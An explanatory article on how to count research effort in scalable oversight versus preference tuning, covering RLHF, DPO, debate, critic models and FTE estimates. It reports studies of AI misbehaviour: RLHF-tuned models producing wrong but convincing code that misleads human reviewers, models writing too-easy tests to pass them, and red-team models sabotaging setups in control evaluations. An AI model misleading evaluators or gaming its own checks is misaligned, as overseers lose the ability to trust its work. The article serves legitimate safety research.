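# Measuring how much research effort goes into scalable oversight and how much into preference tuning

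## What preference tuning and scalable oversight are, and what counts as effort

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, starts out as a program that predicts the next word in text from the internet. All the training its developer does after that is called post-training. Preference tuning is the part of post-training that uses judgments from people or other AI models about which outputs are better. It is a standard step in making a commercial chatbot. Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems accurately on tasks that people cannot evaluate well unaided. Some authors call it "amplified oversight".

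Preference tuning needs a judge, and scalable oversight deals with the case where the judge isn't good enough. Funders of AI safety research have wanted to know how much effort goes into each. The answer depends a lot on what counts as effort, which depends on how the methods work.

### How preference tuning works

The best-known version of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows users' instructions. Before the preference stage, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

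In preference tuning, the developer first samples several answers from the model to the same prompt, and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. OpenAI's labelers saw between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is an efficient way to collect data.

The developer then fits a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. Labelers never supply scores, only choices, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. It sets the probability that a labeler prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

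$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons. If the network scores the preferred answer two points above the rejected one, it gives the labeler's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer two points below, the loss is 2.13. The labels are noisy, since OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

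Last comes the optimization. The language model, which mathematicians would write as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers, produces answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually one called PPO) shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

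The KL term measures how far the model has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the version it started from, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on answers of the kind the starting model gives. Its scores for very different answers are unreliable, and training a model to maximize them can produce bad answers that score highly. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved model's answers.

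Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model. The maximization problem above has an exact solution, in which the best model is $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. So it cancels, leaving

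$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The developer trains the language model directly on this loss, as in ordinary classification, without reinforcement learning or sampling during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimization (DPO) did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with much simpler implementation and more stable training. With DPO, a small group with a public dataset of comparisons can now do research on preference tuning.

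### When the judge cannot tell good work from bad

Neither RLHF nor DPO includes a check on whether the comparisons are correct. If a judge has ten minutes to decide whether a program works, training rewards programs that look right to the judge after ten minutes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using hard programming problems, each with an average of 34 tests to determine whether a solution is correct. They had too few human reviews to fit a reward model, so they based a substitute on a pilot study in which reviewers had checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own. The substitute gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. After RLHF against this reward, ten students with Python experience reviewed programs from the model before and after tuning. They approved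 the tuned model's programs more often, by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs barely rose. The reviewers' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The tuned model's wrong programs often passed every test the reviewers wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers had to rely mostly on their own tests. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the original's, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of human judgments, the model did get better at the task and misled people far less often, which suggests that the judgments caused the problem.

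Ten reviewers is a small sample, and the rise in their error rates only just reaches conventional statistical significance (p = 0.049). But error rates also rose among 35 reviewers who judged answers to questions about long passages of text, where the reward models did come from real human judgments. Those reviewers' approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Giving reviewers more time would probably solve the problem for short programs. It would help less in the case that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes, in which an AI system more capable than any human writes a million lines of extremely complicated code and someone has to say whether it is safe to run.

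### Debate, weak-to-strong generalization and AI-assisted critique

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports and only has to assess the point where the argument stops. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser who argued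 for the wrong answer half the time. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. A system that wins debates also may not be honest, and Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, lists the link between winning and honesty among the claims that a safety argument built on debate would have to establish.

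Research on weak-to-strong generalization studies how much a stronger model can learn from a weak judge's flawed labels, without improving the judge. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on a task, used its error-prone answers to train a much larger one, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct answers. They measured the "performance gap recovered". If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 80% when trained on correct answers and 70% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% after a change to the training loss. Results were poor on reward modeling, the task closest to preference tuning. Later theory suggests that strong models can't always overcome bad labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations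 of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the effect requires pre-training.

In AI-assisted critique, a model helps the judge by pointing out flaws. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that labelers spotted more flaws when shown critiques written by a model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code review at OpenAI. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs and trained a model, CriticGPT, to point them out. It caught more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers, who took around fifty minutes per program. It also reported bugs that did not exist, though a person working with it reported fewer of those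 than the model alone. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) extends the approach to weak AI supervisors, which can usefully criticize work that they could not do or grade themselves. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, so anyone who sorts research by technique would count this scalable oversight work as preference tuning.

### How RLHF went from a safety proposal to a product

Preference tuning and scalable oversight have overlapped from the beginning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people which of two video clips, each a second or two long, they preferred. The experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Teaching a robot to do a backflip took about 900 judgments, according to DeepMind (2017), whose safety team did the work jointly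 with OpenAI. The motive was safety, since a programmer who writes down a goal slightly wrong may get dangerous behavior. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents the method as a way to avoid writing goals down at all.

Paul Christiano, who led much of this work, saw RLHF as a starting point. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls wanting to get a basic version working so that researchers could take up its deeper problems, above all the difficulty of evaluating what an AI system does. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 with a similar plan to start with RLHF and go beyond it using debate. His team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it looked ready for production, and some members left the team to apply it to OpenAI's products.

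The result was InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest version used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's initial training. A technique that improves a product this much with so little computing doesn't need charitable funding. It is less clear how much of the later commercial boom RLHF explains. A commenter on Christiano's essay estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited most of that to RLHF. Christiano replied that ordinary training on good dialogs would have had much the same effect. Either way, the major companies adopted RLHF. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes RLHF and its variants as what all the labs do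 to align current models, and adds that the approach probably won't work for superhuman ones.

If companies will pay for RLHF anyway, a grant for more of it adds little, and a foundation or government would do better to find out what the companies have left undone. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that funders who ignore what companies are likely to research may waste money duplicating it. Nobody can determine whether companies neglect scalable oversight without first choosing a unit of research effort.

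### Units of effort

People are the most natural unit of effort, but a plain headcount treats a professor who works on debate one afternoon a week the same as a researcher who does nothing else. Counting full-time equivalents (FTEs) fixes this. One FTE is the work of one full-time person, so four people at quarter time add up to one. The total still depends on whose time is counted. The 40 contractors behind InstructGPT supplied judgments and did no research. Including labelers, or the engineers who run an established tuning process on each new model, makes preference tuning look much larger than counting only researchers would.

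Grant money measures what outside funders chose to support. It leaves out most research inside companies, which they pay for from their own budgets. Grants also pay salaries, so adding grants to FTEs would count some work twice.

Computing power matters because experiments on large models use so much of it. It can be measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion arithmetic operations per second for a day. Companies rarely publish these figures. McAleese and colleagues, for instance, disclose only that CriticGPT took less computing power to tune than ChatGPT did. A company that retunes its chatbot for release may also use a great deal of computing power without doing any research.

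FTEs, money and computing power are inputs to research, and papers are an output. Papers are public, so anyone can check a count of them, but Delaney and colleagues warn that companies leave some safety research unpublished, sometimes to keep it from competitors and sometimes to avoid the trouble of writing a paper. Inputs and outputs can also give different ratios between the two fields, even when every count is correct. Suppose 100 FTEs work on preference tuning and publish one paper each per year, while 10 FTEs work on scalable oversight and publish two each. Preference tuning is then ten times as large by FTEs and five times as large by papers, and neither ratio measures which field made more progress.

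### The ratio and the share

The tuning-to-oversight ratio is the effort on preference tuning divided by the effort on scalable oversight, with both in the same unit. Oversight's share is its part of the two combined. Writing $T$ for tuning, $S$ for oversight, $R$ for the ratio and $s$ for the share,

$$R = \frac{T}{S}, \qquad s = \frac{S}{T+S} = \frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

With 90 FTEs on tuning and 10 on oversight, the ratio of tuning to oversight is 9 and oversight's share is 10%, not one-ninth. A share of 4% means a ratio of 0.96/0.04, or 24. The share counts only preference tuning and scalable oversight, so it is not oversight's share of AI safety research as a whole.

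*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of research agendas, has a category called "iterative alignment" for improving models by repeatedly optimizing their outputs. The category includes most preference tuning, and the review estimates that it has more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". The review's estimate for weak-to-strong generalization is 2 to 20 FTEs. If we use 500 for iterative alignment, the ratio of its FTEs to those in weak-to-strong generalization is between 25 and 250, and weak-to-strong generalization's share of the combined total is between 0.4% and 3.8%. These numbers overstate the gap between preference tuning and scalable oversight because weak-to-strong generalization is only one of several oversight methods, although the 500 is itself a minimum. The tenfold range in the weak-to-strong estimate changes the ratio by a factor of ten but the share by less than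 four percentage points, so either figure can mislead readers if it is reported without the FTE estimates.

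## Which work counts as oversight and which as preference tuning

To count the researchers or papers in the two fields, we first have to decide which field each one belongs to. Most preference tuning is easy to classify. A paper that speeds up DPO for chatbots is preference tuning on any definition. But CriticGPT, the code reviewer that OpenAI trained with RLHF, could count as preference tuning because of its training method or as scalable oversight because of its purpose. Scalable oversight is a small field, so ambiguous cases like this can make up a large part of it.

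### Three sorting rules

The simplest way to sort research is by technique. Work is preference tuning if it trains a model on judgments of how good outputs are, whether the judgments come from people or AI models, and whether they are comparisons, scores or approvals. All other research on supervising models is scalable oversight. Automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or looking up the answer to a sum, don't count as judgments, and training on those alone belongs to neither field. This technique rule is quick to apply because authors usually name their technique in the title or abstract.

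Under the problem rule, work is preference tuning if the judges can already tell good outputs from bad, and scalable oversight if they can't. Whether the researchers can tell doesn't matter. They need the right answers to score an oversight method, so they choose tasks where they have the answers and the judges don't. If the rule depended on whether anyone could judge the output, it would exclude almost every oversight experiment.

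Under the beneficiary rule, work is preference tuning if its success would improve the products that companies offer when the work is published. It is scalable oversight if it would instead help developers of more capable systems later. Work that does both counts as preference tuning, since companies already have a reason to pay for it. The same method can therefore be classified differently at different dates. When OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in 2017, no product got better, so the work was scalable oversight. The same method is now standard in commercial chatbots. As of 2024, Delaney and colleagues judged debate too early in its development to help deployed systems, and they expected companies to concentrate on methods that bring benefits sooner and more reliably.

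The beneficiary rule is close to circular, though it looks like the right one for a funder. If scalable oversight is defined as work that companies have little reason to pay for, a funder learns almost nothing from finding that they pay for little of it. A method could also change category by succeeding. One researcher, commenting on a 2025 guide to research directions from the foundation Open Philanthropy, guessed that if debate began to improve feedback on ordinary tasks, academics who work on RLHF would notice and adopt it. Debate would then count as preference tuning. Another commenter, a coauthor of the MONA method described below, bet weakly against academics adopting it, because debate involves many fiddly design decisions and expensive training with several AI systems at once.

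The problem rule follows most directly from the definition of scalable oversight as supervision on tasks that people can't evaluate well unaided. Its drawback is that somebody has to read each paper and decide whether the judges could evaluate the tasks well without help.

### Conflicting definitions of scalable oversight

Researchers disagree about that definition, however. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two influential versions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The 2016 version includes cases where people can judge the work well but don't have the time. RLHF therefore counts as a method of scalable oversight under that version, since it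 trained a model to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments. It doesn't count under the 2022 version, because anyone can recognize a backflip and the supervision doesn't require skills people lack.

More recent papers differ on whether a human has to be involved. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes the problem as how to supply human feedback to models that may be superhuman. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. It models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability, with ratings like those in chess, and applies the model to four games, including debate and one about backdoors in code. It also studies chains of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees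 the next. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines scalable oversight more loosely, as a "weaker system" supervising a stronger one, and counts self-critique among the methods.

In a talk titled *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, a longtime leader of alignment research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, describes scalable oversight as training AI systems to help people supervise. The idea is that evaluating work should be easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a model that points out a possible bug, which is much easier for a programmer to confirm than to find. A keyword search would classify the talk as RLHF, even though it describes scalable oversight.

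Whether weak-to-strong generalization counts as scalable oversight depends on which of these definitions we use. It fits "weaker systems supervise stronger ones". But in the lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning*, Hase treats it as an alternative to scalable oversight. On this view, scalable oversight improves people's ability to evaluate, while weak-to-strong generalization relies on the model to generalize correctly from whatever evaluation people can provide.

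Some researchers would rather drop the term "scalable oversight". Open Philanthropy's guide, which accompanied a plan to give out $40 million in grants, described AI critics and debate as scalable oversight methods that researchers could test with "control evaluations". In a control evaluation, a red team replaces some of a setup's AI systems with ones that try to sabotage it. The MONA coauthor objected that scalable oversight aims to produce trustworthy models through training, and that swapping in hostile models afterwards ignores how it is supposed to work, but conceded that much of the previous year's oversight research had involved no training. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research responded that everyone should give up on the term because people use it in many conflicting ways. Shlegeris mostly talks about "recursive techniques for reward generation" instead.

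That phrase is more precise but covers less. It doesn't clearly include debate without training, which generates no reward. "Recursive oversight", another candidate, refers to methods that build strong oversight from weak oversight, and it may exclude debate altogether. A new name wouldn't settle which papers to count, and most existing papers would still use the old one.

### Hard cases

Constitutional AI is the best-known form of AI feedback. Anthropic developed it to make a chatbot harmless without human labels for harm (Bai et al., 2022). Anthropic wrote a short list of principles. The model answered a prompt that invited a harmful reply, criticized its answer in light of a principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, the model produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the one in each pair that better fit a principle. These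 choices replaced human comparisons in fitting a reward model, and the rest was ordinary RLHF.

Constitutional AI is therefore preference tuning under the technique rule, and under the beneficiary rule too, since it improves chatbots. The problem rule gives the same result, though less firmly. People can usually tell whether a chatbot has just explained how to pick a lock, so the AI judge saves labor on a task they could do themselves. If Anthropic used the same procedure to judge code that no person could follow, the procedure would count as scalable oversight. The classification affects claims about current practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production. That is true only if AI feedback doesn't count, because Anthropic trains its Claude models with Constitutional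 AI.

Rubric-based rewards are a newer kind of AI feedback. For each prompt, someone writes a list of criteria with weights, and a language model checks which of them an answer meets. If $c_i(x,y)$ is 1 when answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, a simple version of the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

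Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain has three criteria: telling the patient to call an ambulance (weight 5), asking about other symptoms (3) and avoiding jargon (2). An answer that meets only the first and last scores 0.7. Rubric scoring of this kind is preference tuning under the technique and beneficiary rules. Under the problem rule, the classification depends on who wrote the criteria. If a doctor wrote them, a person has already worked out what a good answer contains and the model only checks for it. If a language model wrote them for a task that no available expert understands, the developer has an oversight problem, which the rubric may hide without solving.

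The classification rules disagree most clearly on critic models. CriticGPT is scalable oversight if classified by the problem it addresses, since it found planted bugs that paid reviewers missed. It is preference tuning if classified by technique, and also if classified by who benefits, because OpenAI can use better code review to train the chatbot it sells today.

In process supervision, people judge each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had labelers mark about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained a reward model to predict the marks, then used it to choose the best of many solutions that a language model had written for each new problem. The chosen solution was correct 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers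 were right. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lists this result under scalable oversight. The case for doing so is that a long argument is easier to judge line by line than as a whole. But the labelers could follow the mathematics, and a computer could check the final answers, so this experiment was preference tuning under the problem rule. It was also preference tuning under the other two rules, because it trained a model on judgments of outputs and made current models better at mathematics.

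MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is about plans that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the reward that follows it. If $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ of a task with $T$ steps, the action at step $t$ gets credit for

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace everything after $r_t$ with an approval score $A_t$, so that the action gets credit only for $r_t + A_t$. The overseer gives a high $A_t$ when the step looks like a good idea given where it might lead. In one experiment, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Under ordinary training, the model can get more reward by writing tests that are too easy and then passing them. With MONA, passing the tests later adds no reward to the step in which the model wrote them, so the model benefits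 from writing easy tests only if the overseer approves of them at the time.

MONA is preference tuning under the technique rule, because the model trains on an overseer's approval. It is scalable oversight under the problem rule, because the overseer may be unable to recognize a scheme that stretches over many steps. It is also oversight under the beneficiary rule, for now. The coauthor in the Open Philanthropy thread thought companies could put MONA into production almost immediately, but saw no point while RLHF and similar methods align models well enough and MONA reduces performance somewhat. The same coauthor listed MONA under "mild optimization", separately from scalable oversight, and suggested combining the two. A count based on researchers' own labels would probably leave MONA out of both fields.

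Weak-to-strong experiments are easier to classify. Burns and colleagues mostly trained models on a weaker model's answers to questions rather than on judgments of outputs, so their work is scalable oversight under the technique rule. It is also scalable oversight under the problem rule, because the weak model often gets the answer wrong, and under the beneficiary rule, because the experiment stands in for people supervising superhuman systems. But one of their tasks was reward modeling, and the technique rule would classify a later paper that studied only that task as preference tuning.

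How the technique rule classifies debate depends on whether anyone trains the debaters. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, each system trains to win, with the judge's verdict as the reward. This is learning from human judgments of outputs, so the rule classifies it as preference tuning. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used debate only at inference, running finished models without training them further. Two models argued over a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges got 88% of the questions right, against 60% without the debate. Because nobody trained the debaters on verdicts, the rule classifies this work as scalable oversight.

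The MONA coauthor thinks that result is backwards because the training is what matters. The theory of debate concerns systems trained until neither can gain by changing its strategy, and off-the-shelf models haven't been trained that way. Still, supervision continues after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that, once a company has deployed a model, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept a single answer. That person can find the answer as hard to judge as a labeler would, so both kinds of debate count as scalable oversight under the problem rule.

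### How existing taxonomies draw the line

In their mapping at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney and colleagues put nearly everything above into one category, "enhancing human feedback". It includes RLHF, Constitutional AI, debate and iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, a developer trains a new model to imitate a person working with many copies of a weaker, trusted model, and then repeats the process. The category also includes weak-to-strong experiments, as a type of AI feedback. Delaney and colleagues assigned each paper to the single category that fit it best, and they put 31 of the 80 in this one.

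This category includes both preference tuning and scalable oversight, so someone would have to sort its 31 papers again to get a ratio between the two. A reader could easily mistake the total for a count of oversight papers, because the summary describes the category as work for cases where people might struggle to give adequate feedback, which is close to a definition of scalable oversight. But the category's key technique is RLHF, and Delaney and colleagues say its methods range from well-understood to speculative. They wanted to compare human feedback with other kinds of safety research, such as interpretability, and one category is enough for that.

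One way to split such a category is to put RLHF and Constitutional AI under teaching models the right objectives. The other group, supervising outputs that people can't evaluate directly, then includes debate, iterated amplification, weak-to-strong generalization and recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems trained on human preferences help train more capable ones. This applies the problem rule to whole methods. It saves a lot of reading, but it puts all AI feedback in the same group whatever the task, and it doesn't settle where critic models and process supervision belong.

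Arb Research's 2025 Shallow Review divides the work more finely than the IAPS scheme does. It has separate entries for iterative alignment, constitutions and other written rules, AI-generated training data, the quality of human preference data, weak-to-strong generalization and debate. The IAPS scheme puts constitutional AI in the same category as debate, while the Shallow Review separates it from both debate and most RLHF. Narrow entries are more useful for measuring the ratio of oversight to preference tuning because readers can regroup them under whichever rule they prefer.

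The Shallow Review also tags entries with the problems they address, but Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, so the tags are a rough guide at best for applying the problem rule. The tag for superintelligent systems fooling human supervisors appears both on AI-generated data and on better human preference data, even though the latter covers routine work such as reducing noise in labelers' choices. Weak-to-strong generalization has a different tag, for systems that hack software supervisors.

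Some counts start with all AI safety research, and the definition of safety then affects the count of preference tuning more than the count of scalable oversight. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University trained a classifier to find safety papers using a definition it developed with subject experts. The definition includes aligning AI systems with human values, which would cover much preference tuning. But papers are less likely to qualify if their main evidence of value is benchmark gains, as it is in many papers on new variants of DPO. A ratio calculated from safety papers alone will probably miss much of the research on preference tuning. ETO says readers should treat its numbers as estimates because no objective definition of the field exists.

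### Ten papers under each rule

The table shows how each rule classifies ten of the papers described so far. Under the beneficiary rule, the classification depends on who stood to gain when the paper came out.

| Paper | Technique rule | Problem rule | Beneficiary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, RLHF for robots and Atari | Tuning | Tuning | Oversight |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Tuning | Tuning | Tuning |
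| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO | Tuning | Tuning | Tuning |
| Bai and colleagues, Constitutional AI | Tuning | Tuning | Tuning |
| Lightman and colleagues, process supervision | Tuning | Tuning | Tuning |
| McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT | Tuning | Oversight | Tuning |
| Farquhar and colleagues, MONA | Tuning | Oversight | Oversight |
| Irving and colleagues, debate as training | Tuning | Oversight | Oversight |
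| Khan and colleagues, debate at inference | Oversight | Oversight | Oversight |
| Burns and colleagues, weak-to-strong | Oversight | Oversight | Oversight |
| **Tuning-to-oversight ratio** | **8/2 = 4** | **5/5 = 1** | **5/5 = 1** |

The technique rule gives a ratio four times as high as the other rules. The problem and beneficiary rules give the same ratio but classify two papers differently. The problem rule counts CriticGPT as oversight and the 2017 work on RLHF as preference tuning, while the beneficiary rule does the reverse, so two counts can match without measuring the same thing. If the beneficiary rule went by who gains today, the 2017 paper would count as preference tuning and the ratio would be 6/4, or 1.5.

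Some of these placements are debatable. Someone who thinks Constitutional AI matters mostly as a way to supervise future systems, and who agrees with *The Oversight Game* about process supervision, would move both to scalable oversight under the problem rule. That would leave three papers on preference tuning and seven on oversight, a ratio of about 0.43. Reasonable people could therefore classify the same ten papers in ways that give ratios from 0.43 to 4.

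Under all three rules, four of the ten papers in the table count as preference tuning and two as scalable oversight. The other four are hard cases, whose classification depends on the rule. Without them, the ratio of preference tuning to oversight papers is 2. It falls to 0.67 if all four count as scalable oversight and rises to 4 if all four count as preference tuning. None of these ratios is an estimate of the real one, because the ten papers are not a random sample. Hard cases are much rarer in the literature as a whole, where a large share of preference tuning papers look like the one on DPO. A careful count would still report the hard cases separately.

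## Counting researchers across the field

Two counts of AI safety researchers came out in 2025. Arb Research estimated full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most of the roughly 70 research agendas in its Shallow Review, and Stephen McAleese (no relation to the CriticGPT paper) estimated them for about 70 organizations. Only Arb's figures separate preference tuning from scalable oversight. They imply between 6 and 60 FTEs of tuning for each FTE of oversight, but both ends of that range are uncertain.

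### Building an oversight total from the Shallow Review

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts iterative alignment, the category that includes most preference tuning, at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", counting the post-training teams at most of the large AI companies. The review gives no figure for scalable oversight as a whole, so we have to add up smaller entries.

Three entries with figures fit the definition of scalable oversight well. Weak-to-strong generalization has 2–20 FTEs. "Supervising AIs improving AIs", which covers keeping track of AI systems that help build stronger ones, has 1–10. "Asymptotic guarantees" has 5–10. Researchers in this area try to prove that a safety process, such as debate, would work if it had good enough human data, enough training time and a large enough network.

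Arb puts asymptotic guarantees under theory and the other two under "Make AI solve it". That heading also covers debate and two kinds of research closer to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In "AI explanations of AIs", researchers build tools that use AI to describe another model's neurons or behavior. In "LLM introspection training", they train a model to predict what such tools would find inside it.

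| Entry in the Shallow Review | Estimated FTEs | Narrow definition | "Make AI solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 2–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Supervising AIs improving AIs | 1–10 | Yes | Yes |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 | Yes | No |
| Debate | No figure | Yes | Yes |
| AI explanations of AIs | 15–30 | No | Yes |
| LLM introspection training | 2–20 | No | Yes |
| **Total FTEs, without debate** | | **8–40** | **20–80** |
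| **Tuning-to-oversight ratio, with 500 for tuning** | | **12.5–62.5** | **6.25–25** |
| **Oversight's share** | | **1.6%–7.4%** | **3.8%–13.8%** |

The ratio is lower for "Make AI solve it", mostly because of the two entries on interpretability, which account for 17 of the 20 FTEs at the low end and 50 of the 80 at the high end. The narrow total is therefore a better estimate of scalable oversight. Excluding asymptotic guarantees would reduce that total to 3–30 FTEs, and the ratio would then range from 17 to 167.

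Arb gives no estimate for debate or for several other entries, but its debate entry names three researchers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and lists Google as a funder. Some of this work is already in the total, because AISI's researchers also appear under asymptotic guarantees and Buhl's safety case for debate is in both entries. If another 10 FTEs work on debate, the narrow total becomes 18–50 and the ratio falls to between 10 and 28. The omission matters most at the low end, where adding 10 FTEs would more than double the total.

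Adding entries can also count the same person twice, since Arb lets people and papers appear under more than one entry. The paper by Engels and colleagues on scaling laws for oversight, for instance, is listed under both weak-to-strong generalization and supervising AIs that improve AIs. If the same few people made up all three narrow entries, the low end would be 5 FTEs instead of 8, and the ratio would be 100.

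Other entries could count as oversight under the problem rule, which depends on whether the judges can tell good outputs from bad. Researchers working on "extracting latent knowledge" (20–40 FTEs) try to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity, partly so that people can supervise it on tasks too hard for them to check. Chain-of-thought monitoring (10–100 FTEs) involves checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior that its final output might hide. Adding both to the narrow total gives 38–180 FTEs and a ratio between 2.8 and 13. This total is generous, because many researchers would call the first interpretability and the second monitoring. But which entries are counted matters as much as the FTE estimates do.

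### What "more than 500" covers

Every ratio above uses exactly 500 for tuning, which is the bottom of Arb's estimate. Arb gives no top. If oversight has at most $S_{\max}$ FTEs, all that follows about the ratio $R$ is

$$R > \frac{500}{S_{\max}}.$$

With the narrow total, $S_{\max}$ is 40 and the ratio is above 12.5. The 62.5 in the table uses the lowest estimates for both oversight and tuning, so it isn't a maximum. If iterative alignment has 1,000 FTEs, the narrow range doubles to 25–125.

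But 500 is a minimum for iterative alignment, not for research on preference tuning. Post-training teams also train models to imitate sample answers and to solve tasks that a computer can check, and neither is preference tuning. Some of their staff run an established process on each new model, which isn't research. Arb defines AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects, but much of what these teams do is ordinary product development. That may be why Arb added "in some sense".

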